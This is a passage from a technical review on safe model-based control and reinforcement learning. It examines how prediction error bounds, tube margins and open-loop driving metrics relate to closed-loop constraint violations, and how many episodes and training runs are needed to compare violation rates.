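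A constructed example shows one source of this excess. Suppose each command moves a robot by $\theta$ times the commanded distance, and the data put $\theta$ between 0.9 and 1.1. Ten commands of 1 metre forward, each followed by one of 1 metre back, return the robot to its starting point whatever $\theta$ is. A tube that records only the range of possible positions does not record that $\theta$ is the same at every step, so each move adds 10 centimetres of uncertainty in both directions. After 20 moves the tube extends 2 metres either way.

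A direct predictor estimates 20 separate coefficients for this forecast and also doesn't use their equality. But if each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the formula above gives a range of ±1.3 metres at 95% confidence. Part of that range is also unnecessary, because the formula covers all the coefficients at once. A 95% interval for this one forecast would be ±0.44 metres.

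The direct predictor's drawback is again its larger number of coefficients, which here widens the margin. With four state variables and two controls, a one-step model has 24 coefficients and the direct predictor for step 20 has 176, so $\rho_j$ rises from 6.6 to 14.9 at 99% confidence. Using the direct predictor also sacrifices physical knowledge, since one-step coefficients often correspond to quantities such as damping, for which an engineer may already have a good estimate. It is also harder to fit, because overlapping stretches of a recording share the same disturbances, and ordinary least squares can give biased coefficients if the fit does not account for this.

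The direct predictor can also produce a plan that satisfies the constraints now but has no acceptable continuation when the controller replans at the next step. This can happen because applying the estimated one-step map twice doesn't quite give the estimated two-step map. Well-designed tubes avoid this problem. Köhler and colleagues conclude that it isn't clear in advance whether the smaller margins improve closed-loop performance, and they don't test it. Their result does not extend to the multi-step loss $L_h$, because a model trained with that loss still chains its predictions.

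### What a tighter bound buys

If the bound is valid, the violation rate can't exceed the level the designer chose, whichever model the controller uses. A better model shrinks the margin, so the robot can take shorter routes. This seems right but incomplete, because the actual violation rate can still change below the permitted level.

Suppose the robot near the wall needs 16 centimetres of margin for noise, plus 30 centimetres for uncertain coefficients with a poor model or 10 with a good one. If both models predict the average position correctly, the robot crosses the wall about 0.0002% of the time with the poor model and about 0.4% with the good one. Both rates are well below the permitted 5%, but the more accurate model leads to about 2,000 times as many violations because its smaller margin lets the robot drive closer to the wall.

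A margin can also reduce safety if it is so large that no plan satisfies it. The controller then has to take a step it can't certify, as Younger's planners did when the hazards were crowded. A tighter error bound makes such steps rarer, so it can improve safety as well as performance.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends this kind of guarantee to nonlinear dynamics. Its agent, SBSRL, draws many possible models from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and requires the expected cost in each one to stay below $d - \Delta_\zeta$. The proof relies on three main assumptions:

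- The noise is Gaussian.
- The true dynamics differ from a prior model by a function whose size has a known limit $B$.
- At least one policy stays below the cost limit, with room to spare, in every model that the prior allows.

With enough samples, one of them probably lies within a distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere. The reserve that covers this remaining error is

$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\,\sqrt{n_s}\;\frac{T^2 c_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

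where $n_s$ is the number of state variables and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With high probability, every policy the agent runs then has an expected cost of at most $d$. As data accumulate, the plausible models become more alike and the agent can choose policies with higher rewards, as one would expect if accuracy mainly buys performance.

For long episodes, the reserve requires a very accurate model. With a limit of 25, four state variables, 1,000 steps and 1 centimetre of noise, keeping $\Delta_\zeta$ down to 5 requires a sampled model within 25 nanometres of the truth. The reserve also requires many samples. With $B = 2$ and 95% confidence, the formula gives a minimum of 8,900, before taking $\zeta$ into account.

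The experiments used 30 samples. On a pendulum and a cart-pole, with five seeds each, two ways of drawing the samples gave no violations. A third gave small violations on the cart-pole, where the largest excess averaged 0.025 against a limit of 1.5. The proof doesn't cover the method used for the main results, which draws a new sample at every step.

A version with five neural networks controlled a real remote-controlled race car, again without a guarantee. It started with 25,000 transitions recorded from a safe but slow policy. Over 75 further episodes and three seeds, the car improved its reward and kept its collision cost within the budget. That budget allowed light contact with the tyres used as obstacles, so the result does not show collision-free driving.

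### A bound that depends on the ensemble

In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) used tubes to filter a learning agent's actions. The agent proposes an action, and the controller searches for the closest action that passes a safety check. An action passes if it starts a plan for which each of five networks predicts a tube of ellipsoids that stays inside the constraints and ends in a region estimated to be safe. If no action passes, the controller continues with its previous plan.

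The safety argument works by induction. The agent starts in a region where a simple backup controller can keep it safe forever, and every plan leads back to such a region, so the agent always has a safe plan. The argument requires bounded disturbances and, more importantly, that the true state lies inside at least one of the five ellipsoids at every step. Gronauer and colleagues call this accuracy assumption very strong, because the networks are reliable only where they have data. They also limited each hidden layer to 20 neurons to keep the computation manageable.

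The experiments used a pendulum, a cart-pole, a robot arm and a simulated drone, with five seeds each. Before training, the agent received 8,000 samples from the backup controller, or less than three minutes of real operation. It committed significantly fewer violations than constrained agents without this filter, but its final reward was slightly lower than that of the best of them. It still committed some violations, so the method's assumptions can't all have held.

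Adding a physics model to each network cut violations about tenfold without any loss of reward, even though the model's parameters were off by 20%. Violations fell to zero on the pendulum and almost to zero on the drone.

This may be the clearest case in which a better model improved safety with the same controller. It is consistent with the idea that accuracy mainly improves performance when the error bound is valid, because the bound here was not valid. Better predictions probably brought the true state inside the ellipsoids more often. The evidence is indirect, because Gronauer and colleagues didn't report prediction error and because a physics model also helps the networks in regions without data, which a longer loss horizon might not do.

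In most runs of the same experiments, the controller had to work without a certified plan in no more than 2% of steps, but in the worst run on the robot arm it did so in about 39%. On the pendulum, planning 9 steps ahead led to faster learning but more violations than planning 5 or 7 ahead. Younger found the opposite effect of a longer horizon. A likely reason is that Gronauer and colleagues' plans must end in the safe region, so a longer plan lets the agent stray further from its data.

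### When the bound is too small

A margin protects the robot only if the errors are as small as the controller assumes. Suppose the controller near the wall assumes a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and keeps its 16-centimetre margin, but the true standard deviation is 20 centimetres. At the edge of its margin, the robot then violates the constraint 20.5% of the time instead of 5%.

A more accurate model can therefore lead to more violations than a less accurate one if the controller's margin is based on too low an estimate of the error. For example, if a model's errors have a standard deviation of 30 centimetres and the controller uses that figure to set a margin of 49 centimetres, the robot crosses the wall in 5% of cases. If the standard deviation is halved to 15 centimetres but the controller uses an estimate of 5, the margin shrinks to 8 centimetres and the violation rate rises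 to 29%.

Multi-step training could produce this situation if the designer set the margin from the lower test error, because an improvement on recorded data may not extend to the plans the controller chooses. CAP would respond to the resulting violations by raising its penalty, but a controller with a fixed bound would keep violating the constraint at the higher rate. The designer should therefore measure errors on plans the robot has carried out before shrinking a margin.

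## Prediction metrics compared with closed-loop cost

The evidence so far is against using a score on recorded data in place of a count of violations, although such a score is easy to compute and puts nobody at risk. The average distance between predicted and actual positions is a poor guide to how well a car drives. Scores that check a planned path for collisions do better, but they still rank some methods wrongly.

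Most of this evidence comes from autonomous driving, where researchers have tested many models on both recorded and simulated traffic. The models forecast the movements of other road users or propose a path for the car. They are not dynamics models, so the correlation values below don't apply to model-based reinforcement learning, but evaluation in both fields has the same problem. Researchers test a model on situations that someone else's behaviour produced, then let an agent act on the model's predictions and reach situations that its own actions produce.

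### Displacement error

Let $x_{t+j}$ be the true position $j$ steps ahead and $\hat x_{t+j}$ the predicted one. The average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) of a forecast of $k$ steps are

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert x_{t+j}-\hat x_{t+j}\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert x_{t+k}-\hat x_{t+k}\rVert .$$

FDE is roughly the position part of $E_k$ without the squaring. It depends only on the last step, so a planned path that cuts through a parked van but ends at the correct point has an FDE of zero.

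Many predictors output several possible paths, often six, and benchmarks usually score only the path closest to the true one (minADE). A predictor with one correct path and five wrong ones can therefore get a perfect score, even if it assigns the highest probability to a wrong path and the planner acts on it.

Closed-loop tests usually measure safety by the collision rate. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) defines it as the share of episodes with a collision. When the constraint is to avoid collisions, this is the violation rate.

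### Recorded and interactive traffic

In an early study, *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Tran, Wu and colleagues trained predictors on data from a traffic simulator, then used eight of them to drive a car in the same simulator, with 50 scenarios per predictor. They tested a simple planner and a more sophisticated one that accounts for uncertainty.

ADE on the recorded data had no significant correlation with driving performance under the simple planner. Under the sophisticated planner, predictors with larger errors seemed to produce better driving, a result Tran and colleagues dismiss as implausible. When they measured ADE again while the car was driving with each predictor, lower error went with better driving. The changes in correlation they report imply values of about −0.77 for the simple planner and −0.51 for the sophisticated one, where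 −1 would be a perfect negative correlation. With only eight predictors, a correlation of −0.51 could be due to chance.

The study measures driving performance as an average of safety, speed and comfort. It measures safety by the share of time steps with another road user within 1 metre, because the sophisticated planner rarely collided. The study therefore supports measuring prediction error in closed loop, but it doesn't show that this error predicts violations. Measuring this error also requires running the car in the simulator, where one could count violations directly.

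Computation speed also affected driving performance. When the simulator ran in real time, the sophisticated planner drove best with a predictor that assumes everyone keeps a constant velocity, which takes a millisecond to run. More elaborate predictors matched or outperformed it only when the simulation was slowed to give them time to finish. Training with a longer loss horizon doesn't slow the finished model, but using a larger ensemble can, so computation time matters when comparing ensembles on a real robot.

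### Perfect forecasts with two planners

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, paired several predictors with two planners on 50 difficult scenes of 15 seconds each. One planner uses only the most likely forecast for each road user. The other is a contingency planner, which prepares separate plans for different forecasts. The researchers also supplied perfect forecasts, by giving the planners the recorded future. The errors in the table are minADE in metres:

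| Predictor | Error on recorded data | Error in simulation | Collisions, single-forecast planner | Collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 | 0 | 12% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.87 | 14% | 6% |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.94 | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.98 | 16% | 2% |
| Autobot | 0.60 | 1.07 | 14% | 8% |

Even with perfect forecasts, the single-forecast planner collided in six of the 50 scenes, and better prediction could not have prevented those collisions. The contingency planner had fewer collisions with every predictor tested, so in these scenes the choice of planner mattered more than the choice of predictor.

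MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and slightly larger prediction errors, yet it had fewer collisions with the contingency planner. The difference was only three scenes, however, and with the other planner MTR-Mini had more collisions than MTR. The overall driving score reported by Bouzidi and colleagues is better evidence. Under the contingency planner, it did not drop much until the prediction error in simulation exceeded about 1.3 metres. Above some level of accuracy, further gains in prediction seem to improve driving little.

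### A safety-aware score

If distance is the wrong thing to measure, a natural alternative is to check each planned path for collisions. NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, does this by comparing a four-second plan with recorded traffic:

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}+5\,\mathrm{EP}}{12} .$$

NC measures whether the vehicle avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. Failing either can reduce the score to zero. The other terms reward time to collision, comfort and progress along the route.

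Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results and compared such scores with performance on Bench2Drive, which has 220 simulated routes with traffic that reacts to the car. They report these rank correlations with its driving score:

| Measure on recorded data | Correlation with driving score | Methods compared |
|---|---|---|
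| Displacement error | −0.36 (p = 0.43) | 7 |
| Full NAVSIM score | 0.90 (p = 0.002) | 8 |
| Progress alone | 0.83 | 8 |
| Drivable area alone | 0.71 | 8 |
| Time to collision alone | 0.59 | 8 |
| Avoiding collisions alone | 0.45 | 8 |

A useful error measure would have a correlation near −1. The figure of −0.36 doesn't match the seven pairs of values in the paper, which give about −0.14. With only seven methods, neither figure is statistically significant, but a strong relationship can't be ruled out. The approximate 95% intervals are −0.88 to 0.54 for the correlation of −0.36 and about 0.5 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.90.

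The comparison between displacement error and the NAVSIM score is limited because only three methods appear in both sets and the driving scores follow different rules. The methods also differ in their networks, sensors and training data. Their driving scores can vary by about 5 points between runs of the same model, more than some of the gaps between methods adjacent in the ranking.

The driving score combines route completion with infractions, so it isn't a violation rate either. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.60 for hitting another vehicle. A car that hits another vehicle and then finishes the route therefore scores 60, the same as a car that stops safely after 60% of the route. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes completed without any infraction. The eight methods rank in the same order on this measure,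 so the correlation is also 0.90. But a car that fails to finish still lowers the success rate as much as one that crashes.

The collision term may correlate weakly because all eight methods score within a narrow range on it, from 97.8 to 99.5. SafeDrive has the best collision score of the eight but ranks fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. Their explanation is doubtful because they also say that the rules for this comparison relax the time limit and that slow driving is reported separately.

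A report from Waymo is more relevant to the question of loss horizons. Within one family of networks, prediction loss and closed-loop failures fell together as Waymo added data and computation, but the relationship did not hold between families. Two versions of one network trained with different losses share an architecture, so the relationship may hold for them too. However, they differ in their loss, whereas Waymo's models differed in data and computation. More data can improve predictions everywhere, while a new loss may improve some at the expense of others.

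### Collisions without larger errors

A driving model's plans can be closer to the human driver's path in episodes with a collision than in completed episodes. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a model called VaVAM in 34 simulated scenes. The median displacement of its plans from the human path was 1.2 metres in episodes with a collision and 2.0 metres in completed episodes. This compares episodes of one model, so it doesn't show that a more accurate model crashes more. Completed episodes may also last longer, giving the car more time to drift from the human route.

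Their intervention is stronger evidence. They kept the endpoint of each plan and smoothed the path to it, which changed the average displacement by about 3 centimetres. On the same scenes, VaVAM's closed-loop score rose from 23.1 to 39.6. The score of another model, UniAD, rose from 27.8 to 37.3, even though smoothing moved its plans slightly further from the human path.

However, much of VaVAM's gain came from comfort. On the full set of 185 scenes, its comfort score rose from 14 to 97, while its collision-avoidance score rose only from 52 to 54. A third model, LTF, improved from 17.9 to 20.7 overall, but its collision-avoidance score fell from 44 to 38. An aggregate score can therefore improve without a similar improvement in violations, even when it comes from closed-loop driving.

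Distance from the human path is also ambiguous during driving. Swerving around a stopped van increases this distance but may prevent a crash. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) reports the car's maximum distance from the human path as a diagnostic measure, with neither higher nor lower values counted as better.

Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, come closest to testing a change of loss. Their model predicts the car's own path for the next six seconds, and the car follows the prediction until the next one replaces it. Standard training uses only recorded situations. Their alternative also trains the model on the situations the car reaches by following its earlier predictions, which is similar in structure to a multi-step loss. The table shows the collision rate over six seconds on the nuScenes dataset:

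| Time between predictions | Standard training | Closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s (no replanning) | 2.98% | 2.91% |
| 2 s | 2.49% | 2.18% |
| 1 s | 2.74% | 2.00% |
| 0.5 s | 3.95% | 3.10% |

When the model made a new prediction every second, closed-loop training reduced collisions by 27%. At a crowded intersection in another dataset, it reduced the collision rate from 10.1% to 2.1%. But on nuScenes, the models trained with and without it stayed equally close to the human path throughout the drive, so comparing displacement alone would not have identified the safer one.

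Collisions fell without any reduction in long-horizon error, even though lower error was the expected reason for the improvement. This result supports training models on their own predictions, but it also suggests that long-horizon error is a poor measure of the benefit. The model predicts a path rather than the consequences of actions, so a dynamics model trained in a similar way might behave differently.

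### Why scores on recorded data mislead

Recorded traffic doesn't react to the car, so a plan that cuts in front of another driver can look safe because that driver continues as before in the recording. A real driver may brake or swerve. This can't explain every mismatch between prediction metrics and closed-loop cost, because Bouzidi and colleagues and Yadav and Meisen also replayed recorded traffic in their tests. It doesn't apply to the robot among hazards, since the hazards don't move, but it would matter for a delivery robot among people.

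Shifts in the situations the agent visits matter in both fields. Once the car follows its own predictions, it reaches positions and speeds that the human driver never did, and the model has to predict from there. The collision rates in Yadav and Meisen's experiment suggest how this shift can build up. Under standard training, replanning every two seconds was safer than not replanning, but replanning every half second was the most dangerous, presumably because the model repeatedly had to predict from situations that its own earlier predictions had led to. Replanning corrects errors only if the model can still predict well from the states those errors produce.

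A model can have a lower average error than another and still be worse in near-collisions, because these are rare and the average gives them little weight. Bouzidi and colleagues chose scenes in which the car and another road user would reach the same place at nearly the same time. Wayformer's error was 0.87 metres in these scenes, compared with 0.57 metres on the whole dataset. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to the difficulty of the scenes, although the planner's influence on the situations may have added to it.

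### Metrics closer to violations

One improvement is to measure error only near the constraint boundary. For the robot, this means restricting the test to forecasts in which either the true or the predicted position lies within, say, 30 centimetres of a hazard's edge. Selecting forecasts by predicted position alone would leave out those that placed the robot safely in open space when it was actually in a hazard. The error should also keep its sign, so that optimistic errors can be distinguished from pessimistic ones.

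Another option is to ignore distance and count missed violations. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 plans, of which 50 lead into a hazard. The model flags 40 of those 50, and also flags 100 of the 950 safe plans. The missed-violation rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The planner, however, chooses among the 860 plans that the model didn't flag, of which 10, or 1.2%, lead into a hazard. A model that flagged every plan would miss no violations, so the false-alarm rate, here 100 out of 950, should be reported too.

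Calibration asks whether predicted costs are right on average at each level. If $\hat C$ is the predicted cost of a plan and $C$ its true cost, a calibrated model satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C \mid \hat C = c\big] = c \quad \text{for every predicted cost } c .$$

Cost predictions are calibrated if, for example, plans with a predicted cost of 2 have a true cost that averages 2. Researchers can check this by grouping plans by predicted cost and comparing each group's average predicted cost with its average true cost. Calibration isn't enough, because a model that predicts the overall average cost for every plan is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

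Calibration is particularly useful for planning because it can remove the optimism that comes from picking the best of many plans. In a variant of the earlier example with 200 shortcuts, true clearances and prediction errors both had a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The shortcut that looks best has a predicted clearance of 0.78 metres on average, but a true clearance of 0.39. Half the variance in the predictions is error, so a calibrated model would halve every prediction. The planner would choose the same shortcut, but the predicted clearance it compared with its margin would be 0.39 metres on average, which matches the true average.

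This works only if the model is calibrated on the plans the planner considers. Researchers can't establish that from recorded actions, but in a simulator they can start from recorded states, let the planner choose a plan for each one, and execute those plans to measure missed violations and calibration. This takes less computation than running full episodes, though it leaves out the effects of replanning.

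Whichever metric a researcher prefers, the useful test is whether it picks the right model. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, used such a test on simulated humans for training robots, another case of objective mismatch. They let each metric choose a training model and calculated how much reward the resulting robot lost compared with the best available choice. For violation rates $V$, the same measure would be

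$$\text{regret} = \frac{V_{\text{chosen}}-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}} ,$$

which is 0 if the metric picks the safest model and 1 if it picks the most dangerous. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, no metric did well across both tasks and all the ways of representing movement. One widely used measure of similarity to human data chose the worst model in every configuration of an object-handover task, but often chose nearly the best in a driving task.

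### Episodes needed to compare violation rates

To validate any of these metrics, a researcher needs accurate violation rates, and small differences take many episodes to detect. For two models with violation rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual approximation for the number of separate episodes per model is

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} .$$

The constant 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does, which is called 80% power. To tell a rate of 21% from one of 25%, the formula gives

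$$n \approx 7.85\times\frac{0.1659+0.1875}{0.04^2} \approx 1{,}730 .$$

| Violation rates | Episodes per model |
|---|---|
| 25% and 15% | 250 |
| 25% and 21% | 1,730 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 2.74% and 2.00% | 6,600 |

Younger found violation rates of 21% for one planner and 25% for another, using 240 paired episodes each. With 240 unpaired episodes per planner, a real difference of that size would be statistically significant only about 18% of the time. Safer agents need larger tests, because detecting a drop in the violation rate from 2% to 1% takes more than five times as many episodes as detecting a drop from 10% to 5%.

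### Shared layouts and separate training runs

Running both models on the same random seeds can reduce these numbers. The seed fixes the starting layout, so neither model gets an easier set of hazards by luck. Only layouts on which the outcomes differ then provide information about which model is safer. If the outcomes differ on a share $q$ of layouts, and the violation rates differ by $\Delta$, the number of layouts needed is approximately

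$$n \approx 7.85\;\frac{q-\Delta^2}{\Delta^2} .$$

For rates of 21% and 25%, unrelated outcomes would differ on 35.5% of layouts, and the formula again gives 1,730. If the outcomes differ on 20% of layouts, 970 layouts are enough, and if they differ on 10%, about 480 are. This reduction requires an analysis that compares the two outcomes layout by layout, such as McNemar's test.

A shared seed helps more the longer the episodes stay similar. Two robots that take different routes around the first hazard soon face different situations, and a planner that samples its candidates adds more randomness. Researchers can estimate $q$ with a short trial run before the main experiment.

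Testing on more episodes can't make up for training only one model with each loss. Networks trained with the same loss but different starting weights will have different violation rates, so a large test of two networks shows only which of those two is safer. If the true violation rate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between training runs, the difference between one run with each loss has a standard error of at least 5.7 points, which is larger than the 4-point effect in question.

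An experiment with 100 separate episodes per trained model would need about 33 training runs for each loss to detect the effect with 80% power. With 1,000 episodes per model, it would still need about 17. When training takes little compute, it is therefore better to test many models briefly than a few at length. Yadav and Meisen report the spread of their collision rates over seven runs from three seeds, which is better than a single run but still a small sample of training outcomes.

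The same training runs could also show whether a prediction metric correlates with violations within one architecture. For each model, the researcher would record the error on test data, the missed-violation rate and the closed-loop violation rate. Sampling noise in the closed-loop rates would weaken any correlation. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across models, and estimating each rate from 100 episodes adds a standard error of about 4 points, even a perfect metric would show a correlation of only about 0.7.
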